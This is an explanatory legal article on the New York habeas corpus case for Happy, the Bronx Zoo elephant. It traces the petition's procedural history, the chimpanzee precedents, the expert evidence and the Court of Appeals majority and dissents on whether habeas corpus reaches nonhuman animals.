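# Nonhuman Rights Project v. Breheny: the habeas corpus case for Happy the elephant

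## Who was Happy, and what did the case ask a court to do?

*Nonhuman Rights Project v. Breheny* was a New York lawsuit over the captivity of Happy, an Asian elephant who lived at the Bronx Zoo for almost fifty years. In 2018 an animal-rights organisation, the Nonhuman Rights Project (NhRP), asked a judge to free her by habeas corpus, the old procedure for releasing people from unlawful detention. It sued the Wildlife Conservation Society (WCS), the non-profit that runs the zoo, and the zoo's director, James Breheny. NhRP lost at every level. On 14 June 2022 the state's highest court ruled against it five to two. Chief Judge Janet DiFiore's majority opinion in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Breheny* held that habeas corpus protects only human beings.

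### How habeas corpus works

A writ of habeas corpus orders whoever is holding someone to give the court a legal reason for the detention. If there is no good reason, the captive goes free. In New York the writ belongs to the common law, which judges make and change case by case. The legislature has written rules of procedure for it, but DiFiore accepted that the legislature cannot abolish it and that the courts define its scope. NhRP was therefore asking judges to extend judge-made law, which did not require a new statute.

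Under the New York State Senate's *§ 7002. Petition*, the captive "or one acting on his behalf" may begin a case by filing a petition with any justice of the state's trial court. The petitioner names the custodian and the place of detention, if known, and states why the detention is illegal.

A complete outsider can petition on a captive's behalf. In a recent Bronx case, *People ex rel. LaForce v Maginley-Liddie*, a Legal Aid lawyer petitioned for a man in jail awaiting trial for murder, and prosecutors objected that she was not his lawyer of record in the criminal case. Justice Verena Powell (2026) rejected the objection and called the statutory phrase about acting on a captive's behalf "all inclusive". Powell relied on a 2015 decision in a case that NhRP had brought, and lost, for two chimpanzees.

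The custodian does not have to be a government either. DiFiore quoted a 1907 decision holding that the writ reaches restraint "by state or citizen". Eighteenth-century English courts used it to free wives whose husbands had confined them in private madhouses. In *People ex rel. Toriola v Little Neck Nursing Home*, a modern New York case, Rosemary Toriola petitioned on behalf of another woman, Theresa Okolie, against two nursing homes and a hospital. So Happy's case faced no obstacle merely because a stranger had brought it or because a private charity was holding her.

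Casemine's *N.Y. Civil Practice Law and Rules Law § 7003* sets out what the judge does next. If the papers themselves show that the detention is lawful, the judge denies the petition. Otherwise the judge issues the writ "without delay". If the petitioner does not demand the captive's presence in court, the judge can instead issue an order to show cause, which requires the custodian to explain why the captive should not be released. NhRP asked for an order to show cause, so Happy did not have to be brought to court.

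NhRP reads the code to mean that a petition in proper form shifts the burden of proof to the custodian, who must then show that the detention is lawful. DiFiore stressed that the petitioner must show that the confinement is illegal, not just that it exists.

The court must discharge the captive at once if the detention is illegal, and it dismisses the case if the detention is legal. Powell found that the judge who had refused bail to the murder defendant had not properly explained why, but she held that this procedural mistake did not make the detention illegal. The defendant stayed in jail while the matter went back for a properly reasoned order. One of the disputes in Happy's case was whether moving an elephant to a sanctuary counts as a discharge.

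In New York, the "Supreme Court" is the trial court, and its judges are called justices. Its decisions can be appealed to the Appellate Division, which has four regional Departments whose rulings bind trial judges, and then to the Court of Appeals, the state's highest court. NhRP filed on 2 October 2018 in the Supreme Court in Orleans County, at the other end of the state from the zoo, and the zoo had the case moved to the Bronx the following January. Justice Alison Tuitt dismissed it there in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Breheny* (2020). The Appellate Division's First Department unanimously upheld the dismissal later that year, and the Court of Appeals upheld it in 2022.

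### Happy's life and death

Happy was born in the wild in 1971, probably in Thailand, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Happy, an Asian Elephant Who Demonstrated That Her Species Might Be Self-Aware*. She was about a year old when people captured her and brought her to the United States. A safari-park company bought her along with six other calves and kept her first in California and then in Florida. *Happy the Elephant recognized herself in a mirror* (Peltz, 2026) notes that she was named after one of Snow White's seven dwarfs. Presumably, so was Grumpy, the elephant who arrived with her at the Bronx Zoo in 1977. Visitors rode Happy in those years, and she took part in "elephant extravaganzas" that included tug-of-war contests.

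Happy lived with Grumpy for 25 years. In 2002 the zoo put the pair together with two other elephants, Patty and Maxine, who attacked Grumpy. Grumpy fell and never recovered, and the zoo euthanised her. Keepers then separated Happy from Patty and Maxine and gave her a younger companion, Sammie. In 2005 Happy became the first elephant to pass a test of recognising herself in a mirror, which NhRP later used as evidence. Sammie fell ill, and the zoo euthanised her in 2006. NhRP describes the illness as kidney failure, while Tuitt describes it as severe liver disease. The zoo announced that it would acquire no more elephants, and Happy never again shared an enclosure with another elephant.

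Maxine died in 2018, the year NhRP filed its petition. Happy outlived the case by almost four years. Her health failed in the spring of 2026, and the zoo's vets euthanised her on 26 May, at the age of 55, after some weeks of what the Wildlife Conservation Society (2026) called hospice care. They found arthritis and several large, inoperable tumours in her uterus. Zoo officials told Peltz that nobody can diagnose such tumours in a living elephant, and that the median life expectancy for Asian elephants in American zoos is about 45 years.

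The two sides described her last two decades so differently that they might have been talking about two animals.

The Wildlife Conservation Society (WCS) described Happy as a well-tended elderly elephant who did not get on with other elephants. Its staff told Tuitt that keepers bathed her daily, monitored her appetite and droppings, trained her with rewards and checked her feet and teeth, and that in suitable weather she could use a large outdoor exhibit where she could swim. Breheny said that she lived apart from Patty because of her history with other elephants, but that the two could still hear, smell and touch each other. Two senior WCS staff, one of them the zoo's chief veterinarian, said that even short moves within the grounds upset her and that a journey to California could do her lasting harm. In *This Case Has Nothing to Do with "Freeing" Happy* (2022), which WCS published the day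 the Court of Appeals heard the case, the zoo denied outright that it kept her in isolation.

The Nonhuman Rights Project (2026), mourning her death, described the same years as "solitary confinement". It had given Tuitt a much bleaker description of Happy's surroundings: a barn, a bare walled yard of roughly a twentieth of an acre, and an exhibit of just over one acre that the incompatible elephants had to take turns using. Joyce Poole, an elephant biologist who gave evidence for NhRP, watched visitors' videos of Happy and counted five behaviours. She considered only two of them natural, dusting herself and eating grass. Poole also rejected the idea that Happy was antisocial. In forty years the zoo had offered Happy four companions. Happy had liked two of them and lost both, and the other two had attacked her.

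The two sides disagreed partly about what counts as "isolation". Nobody seriously disputes that Happy lived on her own side of a barrier and had limited contact across it. Even *Save Patty*, an appeal by Species Unite, which campaigns against the zoo, says that Happy and Patty could see and smell each other in the barn and occasionally touch trunks through the bars, though the zoo never let them outdoors together. WCS counted that as company and NhRP did not. Whether Happy would have been better off somewhere else is a harder question, and the two sides' expert witnesses flatly contradicted each other on it. No court settled it. Judge Rowan Wilson pointed out in his dissent in the Court of Appeals that the trial court made no finding on the question because it dismissed the case before reaching it.

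Patty is now the zoo's only elephant. She is 57 and has been there since 1973. According to Peltz, the Wildlife Conservation Society (WCS) said in 2006 that it might move the last surviving elephant to another zoo if circumstances were right. NhRP says WCS made a firmer promise, to close the exhibit once only one elephant remained. In July 2026, WCS (2026) said that it was considering relocation and that its staff had visited a sanctuary in Tennessee, but that it had not decided. Preparing a move would probably take a year or more, and some old elephants have died after transport. By mid-September, nothing had changed and Patty was still alone, according to Species Unite's *Help Us Reach 100,000 Signatures for Patty*.

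### What NhRP claimed

The Nonhuman Rights Project (NhRP) aims to have some animals recognized as legal persons, which can hold rights, instead of legal things, which people can own and which cannot hold rights. A legal person is any being or entity capable of holding a legal right. The term has never been confined to humans, since corporations qualify for many purposes. In NhRP's *Verified Petition*, its lawyers wrote that the group had worked for twenty years to make legal persons of animals such as chimpanzees and elephants, and that it does not seek to reform animal welfare legislation. It had already brought six habeas corpus cases for chimpanzees in New York, none of which freed a chimpanzee.

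NhRP claimed only one right for Happy, the right to bodily liberty. It argued, roughly, that habeas corpus protects the freedom of beings who can direct their own lives, and that elephants are such beings. It called elephants autonomous, meaning that an inner cognitive process, not just reflex, guides their behaviour, and attached supporting statements from five elephant scientists. NhRP concluded that autonomy was enough to give Happy the right, and that a court recognising the right would also be recognising her as a person for the purpose of the writ.

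NhRP argued that autonomy was sufficient for the right but avoided claiming that it was necessary. New York extends habeas corpus to humans who cannot choose anything, including people who are permanently unconscious, and NhRP did not want to change that. It also used this protection to make a second argument, based on equality. It argued that if a human with no capacity for choice has the right, it is arbitrary to refuse it, purely because of her species, to an elephant who has that capacity.

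NhRP also made a more technical argument, based on trust law. New York allows people to set up trusts for the care of certain animals, and NhRP had created one for Happy. It argued that only a person can be the beneficiary of a trust, so the legislature had already accepted that some animals are persons. This seems like too broad a conclusion to draw from a law about providing for pets.

The last step of the argument relied on the common law presumption that persons are free unless some law provides otherwise. If Happy was a person, her detention was "per se unlawful", and the zoo would have to justify it or let her go.

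NhRP asked the court first to order the zoo to justify holding Happy, then to declare that she had a right to bodily liberty, to order her immediate release, and finally to decide where she should live. Release would have meant moving her to a sanctuary, and NhRP suggested a 2,300-acre one in California run by the Performing Animal Welfare Society. By the time of Tuitt's decision, a second sanctuary, in Tennessee, had also offered her a home for life, and neither would have charged the zoo.

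NhRP did not allege that the zoo had broken any welfare law, and it told the court that the zoo's compliance was "irrelevant". In its view, the wrong was that Happy "is imprisoned at all", whatever the conditions. NhRP wanted the court to see Happy as it would see an innocent man, who is wrongly imprisoned even if the prison is clean and well run.

This choice was partly a response to an earlier defeat, though it looks strange for a client whom newspapers had called the zoo's loneliest elephant. In 2015, the Appellate Division's Fourth Department rejected NhRP's petition for a chimpanzee named Kiko. According to Tuitt, the judges thought NhRP was complaining about the conditions of Kiko's confinement, and held that habeas corpus is no remedy for that because it tests only whether someone may be confined at all. NhRP thought the judges had misread its petition, and drafted Happy's to prevent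 the same misreading.

The zoo's defence would also have been strongest against a welfare claim. The Association of Zoos and Aquariums had accredited the zoo and confirmed in April 2018 that its elephant programme met the association's standards, and federal inspectors visited unannounced at least once a year. Even if the claim had succeeded, Happy might only have got a larger yard. But a ruling that Happy was a legal person would have given lawyers an argument for other elephants, and perhaps for other autonomous animals, however well their owners treated them.

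WCS criticized this ambition in its 2022 statement, accusing NhRP of caring about "winning a legal argument, not what is best for Happy". The charge has some merit, since NhRP had explicitly told the court that it was not seeking improved welfare for her. But the same petition describes what close confinement and solitude do to elephants, from arthritis to depression, and NhRP clearly believed that Happy would be happier in California. It offered the suffering as evidence of what a loss of liberty means to an elephant, not as the legal wrong itself.

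The case depended on whether Happy could be a legal person. If she could, the zoo could not defend itself by citing the baths and foot X-rays it gave her. A judge who decided she could not be one could dismiss the case without considering the size of her yard, her years without a companion since 2006, or whether the zoo was a good place for an elephant.

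## Why did Justice Tuitt call Happy autonomous and still dismiss the petition?

Tuitt dismissed the petition because she thought earlier appellate decisions about chimpanzees bound her. A New York trial judge cannot overrule the Appellate Division, however persuasive she finds the arguments, so the two sides spent the first six months fighting over which Department's decisions governed Happy's case.

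### The move from Orleans County to the Bronx

NhRP was open about why it had filed so far from the zoo. Orleans County is in the Fourth Department and the Bronx is in the First. According to Steven Wise, NhRP's founder, who argued the case, the First Department insisted that only humans can have legal rights, while the Fourth had called it common knowledge that animals can be legal persons (Wise, in *NhRP Seeks Appellate Review of Order to Transfer New York Elephant Rights*).

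The Fourth Department's remark came from *People v. Graves*, a June 2018 decision. Choplin (2018), in *World's First Habeas Corpus Order Issued On Behalf Of An Elephant*, quoted the judges as writing that personhood "can and sometimes does attach to nonhuman entities", including animals. The remark was weak support for animal personhood. According to the zoo's lawyer, Kenneth Manning, *Graves* was about a car dealership. The judges cited NhRP's case for the chimpanzee Kiko, which NhRP had lost without the Fourth Department deciding whether a chimpanzee could be a person.

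Still, the filing got further than most of NhRP's chimpanzee petitions, which trial judges had refused to order anyone to answer. On 16 November 2018, after a 40-minute argument by telephone, Justice Tracey Bannister of Orleans County signed an order to show cause. NhRP called it the world's first habeas corpus order for an elephant. The ABA Journal's *Judge takes first step to decide whether Happy the elephant should be* attributed that description to NhRP and did not adopt it.

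The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Petitioner-Appellant's Motion for Permission to Appeal* (2019) correctly notes that a show-cause order does the same job as a writ. But Bannister had only ordered the zoo to appear and defend itself, and had not decided that Happy was a person or that the zoo was holding her unlawfully. Bannister later told the lawyers that she had hesitated to sign the order, and that her "sole reason" for signing was to let NhRP put its arguments on the record.

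The hearing took place in the small town of Albion on 14 December. According to the New York Supreme Court (2018) transcript, Wise used a bottle of water to explain legal personhood. He said rights are like water, and a person is the container that the law pours them into. Manning replied that the two sides agreed only that Happy was an elephant. He accused NhRP of going from courthouse to courthouse until it found a judge who agreed with it. The Wildlife Conservation Society, which owns the zoo, repeated the charge that day in *Orleans County Supreme Court Grants Bronx Zoos Motion for Change of Venue*. Wise more or less admitted to forum shopping, but said the legislature had invited it by letting a petitioner go to any justice in the state.

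Bannister agreed that any justice could sign the first order, but she thought the hearing belonged in the county where the zoo held Happy. She said a judge would eventually have to hear experts from both sides on whether and where to move Happy, and she could hardly imagine a less convenient place for that than Albion. She left every other question to the Bronx judge because she did not want to bind a colleague of equal rank.

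NhRP objected that the law let Bannister hold the hearing in the county where she had issued the order, and that having chosen to do so, she could not transfer the case. The argument had some basis in an earlier ruling. In 2015, in NhRP's case for two laboratory chimpanzees, Hercules and Leo, Justice Barbara Jaffe in Manhattan found that the same provisions did not require her to move the case to the chimpanzees' county, according to the Animal Legal & Historical Center. But Bannister signed the transfer on 18 January 2019 and stood by it after a telephone hearing in February. The Fourth Department refused permission to appeal on 8 April.

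### The chimpanzee decisions

The Third Department ruled first, in December 2014, on a chimpanzee named Tommy whose owners kept him in a cage in a warehouse. In *People ex rel. Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Lavery*, Presiding Justice Peters (2014) wrote that Tommy was not a person for the purposes of habeas corpus, because no court had ever treated an animal as one and because chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties or be held legally accountable for their actions.

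A month later the Fourth Department decided Kiko's case, usually called *Presti* after his owner, without addressing that question. The judges treated the case as a complaint about the conditions of Kiko's confinement. They also reasoned that habeas corpus is only for someone entitled to immediate release, and NhRP wanted to send Kiko to a sanctuary.

NhRP then filed new petitions for both chimpanzees in Manhattan, which is in the First Department, and lost again. In the June 2017 ruling, *In re the Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc., on behalf of Tommy* (2017), the judges first found that these were repeat petitions and that nothing had changed to justify them. That was enough to decide the case, but they also said that nothing in New York law supported treating a chimpanzee as a person. NhRP had pointed out that infants and comatose people cannot bear duties either, and the judges answered that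 these are "still human beings, members of the human community". They also agreed with the Fourth Department about sanctuaries, and said that rights for animals were a matter for the legislature.

So the move to the Bronx made NhRP's case considerably harder, though it might have lost in Orleans County too. There it would have had to overcome *Presti* and persuade Bannister that the remark in *Graves* counted for more than the Third Department's ruling on Tommy, but no Fourth Department decision was against it on personhood. In the Bronx, the 2017 decision was against it on both personhood and transfer to a sanctuary.

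NhRP's strongest support was an opinion by a single judge. In May 2018 the Court of Appeals refused to hear an appeal from the First Department's ruling. Fahey (2018), in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Lavery*, agreed with the refusal because he would probably have upheld the ruling on the ground that these were repeat petitions. But he wrote separately to say that the court had not decided the underlying question and would eventually have to address it.

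Eugene Fahey thought the First Department's argument about duties failed once it made an exception for humans who have none. Nobody objects to a habeas petition for a baby or for a parent with dementia. In his view, the only argument left was that a chimpanzee is not human. He wanted courts to ask whether a chimpanzee has the right to liberty that habeas corpus protects, and to answer by looking at what chimpanzees are like. He wrote that it might be arguable that a chimpanzee is not a person, but "there is no doubt that it is not merely a thing."

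Fahey also thought the First Department had misread the cases it relied on when it addressed sanctuaries. In one earlier case, a prisoner wanted to move from a special housing unit to another part of the same prison, and the Court of Appeals held that he could not use habeas corpus to do so. But it had allowed the writ for a prisoner whom officials had moved to an institution for the insane and who wanted to return to prison, because the two places were different in kind. Fahey thought the same was true of a cage and a primate sanctuary. His reading of the cases seems right, but it did not bind anyone because he was explaining his own vote on whether to hear an appeal.

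### The evidence about elephants

NhRP supported its petition with affidavits (sworn written statements) from five elephant scientists: Joyce Poole, Karen McComb, Cynthia Moss, and Lucy Bates and Richard Byrne, who wrote jointly. Tuitt summarised the affidavits at length. The scientists said that elephants remember a great deal about their social world, teach their young, solve problems together and adjust a plan when they sense danger. They also said that wild African elephants try to lift a dying companion with their tusks and trunks, and that once they give up they may stand guard over the body or cover it with earth and branches.

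Much of this evidence came from field studies of African elephants, including one that had run for forty years, whereas Happy was an Asian elephant in a zoo. The scientists said that the two species share the relevant abilities. In his own affidavit, Breheny called theirs near-verbatim copies of one another, full of anecdotes about wild elephants, and complained that none of them considered Happy or her needs. DiFiore later repeated that NhRP's experts had not commented on Happy's particular circumstances. But Poole's later statements, which Tuitt also described, did discuss Happy's behaviour, her enclosure and her history with other elephants.

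The other evidence about Happy as an individual was her mirror test, which Joshua Plotnik, Frans de Waal and Diana Reiss published in 2006 as *Self-recognition in an Asian elephant*. They gave Happy access to a very large mirror at the Bronx Zoo, along with Maxine and Patty, the two elephants who had attacked her companion Grumpy. Once the elephants were used to the mirror, the researchers painted a white cross on one side of each elephant's head, where she could see it only in the mirror. They put an invisible mark on the other side to check that she was not just reacting to the feel or smell of the paint. Happy repeatedly touched the white cross with her trunk, but Maxine and Patty did not pass the test.

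One success out of three shows that an elephant can recognise herself in a mirror, but it is little evidence of how many can. The two failures don't show that Maxine and Patty lacked self-awareness, since an animal who throws dirt over herself every day may not care about a spot of paint. NhRP's experts argued from Happy's result that an elephant who recognises her reflection must have a mental picture of herself as a separate being. They linked this to the kind of memory people have of their own lives, and linked that memory to the ability to pursue goals of one's own. The first step is fairly convincing, but the later ones rely on what accompanies self-recognition in humans, and no witness was cross-examined about them.

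The zoo's evidence concerned Happy's welfare and the risks of moving her. Besides Breheny, its witnesses were Patrick Thomas, the zoo's associate director, and Paul Calle, its chief veterinarian. Thomas and Calle described her care, warned against a move, and swore that to the best of their knowledge she was healthy and well adapted to the zoo. Thomas was particularly worried about taking her away from the keepers she knew. NhRP answered that none of the three had published peer-reviewed research on elephants or studied them in the wild. Poole wrote that zoos often predict that a move will go badly and are often wrong, and she gave examples of troubled zoo elephants who had flourished after moving to sanctuaries. According to DiFiore, however, the California sanctuary conceded that unrelated elephants living together in captivity may not get along.

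The two sets of affidavits mostly did not address each other's points. NhRP's scientists knew far more than the zoo's staff about elephants in general, but far less about Happy. The zoo did not seriously dispute that elephants are intelligent. The two sides disagreed mainly about whether Happy would be better off in a sanctuary, and on NhRP's own theory that question arose only after a court had recognised her right to liberty.

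### What Tuitt decided

According to the timeline in the Nonhuman Rights Project's *The fight to free Happy*, Tuitt heard nearly five hours of argument on 23 September 2019, nearly four on 21 October and more than three on 6 January 2020. Between hearings, she temporarily barred the zoo from moving Happy out of the state. She heard only lawyers' arguments, and the hearing with expert witnesses that Bannister had expected never took place.

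Tuitt signed her decision on 18 February 2020, and the county clerk entered it the next day. She first held that NhRP was entitled to bring the case on Happy's behalf, but then granted the zoo's motion to dismiss. In an analysis that began with the word "Regrettably", she explained that she was bound by the Appellate Division's decisions, which held that animals are not "persons" who can use habeas corpus.

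Her account of those decisions is muddled. She cited the First Department's 2017 ruling for the rule that animals are not persons, then wrote in the next sentence that the First Department had not addressed the question. Earlier in the opinion, she quoted several paragraphs of the same ruling but attributed them to the Fourth Department's decision about Kiko. She also treated Fahey's opinion as a comment on the Third Department's ruling, when he was discussing the First's. She finally named the Third Department as the source of the rule that bound her.

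None of this changed the result, because the First Department had said that chimpanzees were not persons, and a Bronx judge had to follow that ruling. In 2015, before the First Department ruled, Jaffe had concluded that the Third Department's decision bound her in Manhattan, and the same reasoning would have applied in the Bronx if the First Department had said nothing.

It is less clear whether Tuitt also dismissed the case because NhRP wanted a transfer to a sanctuary. DiFiore said that she did, and so did *New York Court of Appeals Roundup* (Russell and Mann, 2022). Tuitt described that reasoning when discussing the chimpanzee cases. But the only reason she gave for not sending Happy to a sanctuary was that she would first have to find that Happy was a person, so she seems to have decided the case on personhood alone.

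The rest of the opinion reads almost as if NhRP had won. Tuitt said she was "extremely sympathetic to Happy's plight". She agreed that Happy was more than a legal thing and called her "an intelligent, autonomous being" who deserved respect and dignity and "may be entitled to liberty". She found NhRP's arguments for moving Happy from her "solitary, lonely one-acre exhibit" to a sanctuary "extremely persuasive".

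NhRP treated the decision as a victory despite the dismissal. Choplin wrote in *Bronx Supreme Court Justice Breaks Ground for Elephant's Right to Liberty* that Tuitt had "essentially vindicated" NhRP's legal arguments and factual claims, and had rejected the zoo's view that staying there was good for Happy. Elizabeth Stein, one of NhRP's lawyers, went further in the Courthouse News Service's *Bronx Zoo Defeats Habeas Suit on Behalf of Happy the Elephant*, crediting Tuitt with acknowledging that elephants are beings "whose right to bodily liberty must be recognized". But Tuitt had written only that Happy "may" be entitled to liberty, and had held that the law did not let her recognise such a right.

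The long list of elephant abilities in Tuitt's opinion, from empathy to an awareness of death, is part of her summary of NhRP's case. It appears under the heading "The NhRP's arguments", and she summarized the zoo's case in the same way a few pages later. Her statement that the affidavits "demonstrate" these abilities belongs to that summary, though it sounds like a finding. The phrase "uncontroverted scientific evidence" also comes from a sentence about what NhRP argued.

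Tuitt did say in her own voice that Happy was intelligent and autonomous, but she did not need that statement to decide the case. A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss asks whether the claim would fail even if the facts alleged were true, and Tuitt concluded that it would, however intelligent Happy was. She did not compare the witnesses or explain why she believed some over others.

Tuitt also did not say what she meant by "autonomous". The affidavits defined it as having behaviour guided by an inner process and not just reflex, which might be true of a great many animals. Wise had told Bannister that an autonomous being can freely choose how to live her life, a much more demanding definition that he attributed to one of the experts. Happy could easily meet the first definition without meeting the second.

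The two judges who dissented in the Court of Appeals, Rowan Wilson and Jenny Rivera, later treated Tuitt's remarks as findings of fact. This matters little for Happy's general intelligence, which DiFiore's majority called "essentially undisputed". It would be a mistake to treat Tuitt's remarks about the sanctuary the same way, because the evidence on it conflicted and an advocate's argument can be "extremely persuasive" before anyone has tested the other side's witnesses. Wilson himself accepted that Tuitt had made no finding about the sanctuary, or about whether Happy's conditions were bad enough to justify the writ.

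### The appeal to the First Department

NhRP appealed in July 2020. It had to persuade the First Department to abandon what it had said about chimpanzees in 2017. One of the five judges on the new panel, Sallie Manzanet-Daniels, had also sat on the 2017 panel. NhRP argued that the court's earlier remarks about personhood were dicta, comments made in passing that do not bind later judges. The argument was reasonable, because the court had already rejected the chimpanzee petitions as repeats before it discussed personhood.

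The First Department unanimously rejected the appeal on 17 December 2020, in an opinion a couple of paragraphs long. The judges called the reasons for their 2017 decision "alternative holdings", meaning that each was a sufficient ground for that decision and so counted as law. Habeas corpus was therefore "limited to human beings". They said that recognising other species as persons, even for some purposes, would lead to "a labyrinth of questions" that judge-made law was badly equipped to answer and that were better left to the legislature. They did not mention Fahey's criticisms or anything Tuitt had said about Happy's mind. The Bronx Zoo (2020) said that common sense had won.

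The First Department's precedents did not bind the Court of Appeals, but that court takes only about 5 per cent of the cases people ask it to hear. It had already refused three times to hear NhRP's chimpanzee cases. According to NhRP, two of the seven judges had to vote to hear Happy's case, and Fahey was still on the court. On 4 May 2021, the court agreed to hear the case. Fahey retired the following January, four months before oral argument.

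## Why did the majority hold that habeas corpus protects only humans?

On 14 June 2022 the Court of Appeals held that Happy was not a "person" for habeas corpus purposes, so NhRP could not use the writ to get her out of the zoo. Judges Michael Garcia, Madeline Singas, Anthony Cannataro and Shirley Troutman joined DiFiore's opinion. Rowan Wilson and Jenny Rivera each wrote a dissent. Wilson would have sent the case back to the trial court for a hearing, though he accepted that the zoo might win there. Rivera would have granted the writ at once and had Happy moved to the sanctuary in California.

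Wilson's outcome is easier to defend, because nobody had yet tested the conflicting evidence about moving Happy. Rivera thought that evidence mattered less, arguing like NhRP that captivity in a zoo wrongs an autonomous animal however good the care is. Wilson thought the debate about personhood was a distraction: "Happy is an elephant." He asked whether an elephant's captivity could ever be so cruel that a court should be able to review it. This question made Happy's living conditions central again, although NhRP had told the trial court that it was not complaining about them.

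### The argument from humanity

DiFiore reasoned that habeas corpus enforces a legally recognised right to liberty, and that in New York only humans have this right. They have it, she wrote, "because they are humans with certain fundamental liberty rights recognized by law". On this reasoning, an elephant's intelligence or autonomy was irrelevant.

One test of this is to compare Happy with an infant, a corporation and one of the adults whom New York judges freed from slavery in *Lemmon v People*, an 1860 decision that both dissenters relied on.

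| | Infant | Corporation | Enslaved adult in *Lemmon* | Happy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human? | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Able to bear legal duties? | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Has a body to confine? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Could live without a custodian? | No | Does not apply | Yes | No |
| Can use habeas corpus? | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The only differences between Happy and an infant are that the infant is human and can use the writ. So the majority needed to show either that being human is itself relevant to who can use the writ, or that Happy and the infant differ in some other relevant way.

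DiFiore argued that animals have no right to liberty, citing a statute that makes the state the owner of most wild animals and two nineteenth-century cases about owning animals. She added that no court in any American state had ever applied the writ to an animal. Wilson replied that earlier cases could not have settled a question nobody raised in them. He also pointed out that one of the cases she cited, *Mullaly v People* (1881), had abolished an old rule that taking someone's dog was not larceny, because times had changed. He was less convincing about the other, *Pierson v Post* (1805), which mentions the "natural liberty" of wild animals. That case was a dispute between two men over a hunted fox, and the phrase means that nobody has caught the animal yet, not that it has a right against the hunter.

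NhRP argued in its reply brief that the answer would depend on "the intrinsic nature of elephants as a species", as quoted in the Nonhuman Rights Project's *The Latest Briefs in New York Elephant Rights Case* (2021). On the day of oral argument, the Wildlife Conservation Society said it was focused on what was best for Happy as an individual. DiFiore's treatment of autonomy made both points irrelevant, because she reasoned that a human captive's right to use the writ does not depend on cognitive abilities either.

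This is true, but it doesn't refute NhRP's claim, which was only that autonomy was enough for the right, not that it was necessary. Being a pensioner can be enough to get a cheap bus fare even though students get one too. Farming groups that backed the zoo attacked the claim more directly. According to Wills, a law scholar at the University of Leicester who wrote about the ruling in the *UK Journal of Animal Law*, they argued that pigs, chickens and horses are autonomous too. Since they did not think farm animals were entitled to freedom, they argued that Happy should be refused hers.

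### Slaves, wives and children

The dissenters answered DiFiore's first premise mainly with history, arguing that judges had used habeas corpus to free people whose right to liberty the law did not yet recognise.

Somerset's case (1772) concerned James Somerset, whom Charles Steuart had bought in Virginia and brought to England. Somerset ran away, and Steuart had him seized and put on a ship to Jamaica to be sold. Three abolitionists petitioned for a writ of habeas corpus. Lord Mansfield freed Somerset on the narrow ground that Steuart's written answer did not give a sufficient legal reason for holding him. He added that slavery was so odious that only "positive law", meaning law expressly laid down, could support it.

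*Lemmon* began in 1852, when Juliet Lemmon stopped in New York on her way from Virginia to Texas with eight people she claimed as slaves. Louis Napoleon, a free Black abolitionist, petitioned for habeas corpus on their behalf, and Judge Elijah Paine freed them. The Court of Appeals upheld his decision in 1860, even though the United States Supreme Court had held in *Dred Scott* that Black people could not be American citizens. Wilson pointed out that DiFiore herself had recently called Paine "heroic".

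These cases show that a captive did not lose the protection of the writ by being someone's property. Wise (2010) described Somerset as having changed from a legal thing into a legal person, but that may be too simple. The Cambridge book *Legal Personhood* notes that many scholars think the legal status of slaves was less clear-cut than people often suppose.

The law also partly supported the captives already. A New York statute freed slaves whose owners brought them into the state, and Paine relied on it, though he also held that by the law of nature nobody could own a slave. So Rivera overstated the case when he wrote that the *Lemmon* court freed people whose fundamental rights had no recognition at all. In Somerset's case, Mansfield found no English law that allowed Steuart to do what he had done.

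The cases about wives vary in the same way. Under the doctrine of coverture, a woman's legal existence merged with her husband's when she married. An English court still freed Catherine Marsden, whose husband had lured her to his city and locked her in a hayloft. It also freed Lady Rawlinson, whose husband, Michael Lister, had kidnapped her as she left church. But there the judges accepted that a husband had "coercive power" over his wife. They relied on the couple's separation agreement, which had weakened that power, so Rawlinson was enforcing a right she already had.

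The best example for Wilson is probably Anne Bissell, a six-year-old whose parents fought over her in 1774. Mansfield acknowledged the father's "natural right" to custody but overrode it because the father was bankrupt and had behaved badly towards the mother. He sent Anne to a school where both parents could visit her.

A group of habeas lawyers and scholars had supported Happy with a similar argument in a brief that NhRP paid to print. In *Brief of Amici Curiae Habeas Corpus Experts for Plaintiffs-Appellants* (Fisher-Byrialsen, 2021), they wrote that courts had repeatedly used the writ in disputes over families, slavery and wartime detention, in ways that the law of the time made unlikely. But in the summary they claimed only that extending it to animals was "arguably consistent" with this history.

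In reply, DiFiore conceded that the writ had protected human beings "whose rights had not yet been properly acknowledged through established law". If so, a captive can win recognition of a right through the petition itself, and the lack of a law recognising Happy's right is not enough to reject her petition. DiFiore's argument therefore depended almost entirely on her second premise, that only humans can have the right.

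She also called the analogy between Happy and enslaved people or abused women and children "an odious comparison with concerning implications". The dissenters had anticipated this objection. Wilson opened his opinion with Ota Benga, a Mbuti man from the Congo whom the Bronx Zoo had displayed in its monkey house in 1906. He spent several pages on how white people had used comparisons with animals to justify slavery, and criticised animal-rights campaigns that set pictures of lynchings beside pictures of slaughter. This was one of his reasons for not calling Happy a person. Rivera replied that nobody was equating anyone with an elephant. She argued that the writ had been available to people even while the law refused to recognise their full humanity.

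The dissenters have the stronger argument here. They were comparing what judges had done, not the worth of the captives, and calling the comparison "odious" does not answer that point. But DiFiore could have made a stronger objection. The people in the old cases were human all along, and the law had been wrong to treat them as less. Judges who freed them were applying a right that free men already enjoyed to people whom the law had unjustly left out. The cases show that judges can act before legislatures do, but not that the law has unjustly left out elephants.

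### Is the argument circular?

Rivera called the majority's reasoning "question begging in its purest form". As she put it, animals cannot use the writ because they are not human, and humans can use it because they are not animals.

Rivera was right that DiFiore's reasoning was circular. NhRP was asking the court to change the law, and DiFiore accepted that courts define the scope of the writ. A court deciding whether to extend a right cannot settle the question by pointing out that nobody has extended it yet. The reasoning would not be circular if DiFiore was only describing existing law, as when someone says that only citizens may vote because the law gives the vote to citizens.

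The word "person" does not settle the question. According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *People and Persons* (2026), the philosopher John Dewey argued in the 1920s that legal "persons" are roughly whatever the law makes them. Wise wrote that the Court of Appeals had long treated personhood as a question of public policy, not biology. If so, Happy's species alone would not decide whether she is a person, and neither would her intelligence, which is awkward for NhRP. The court would need some reason for where it drew the line.

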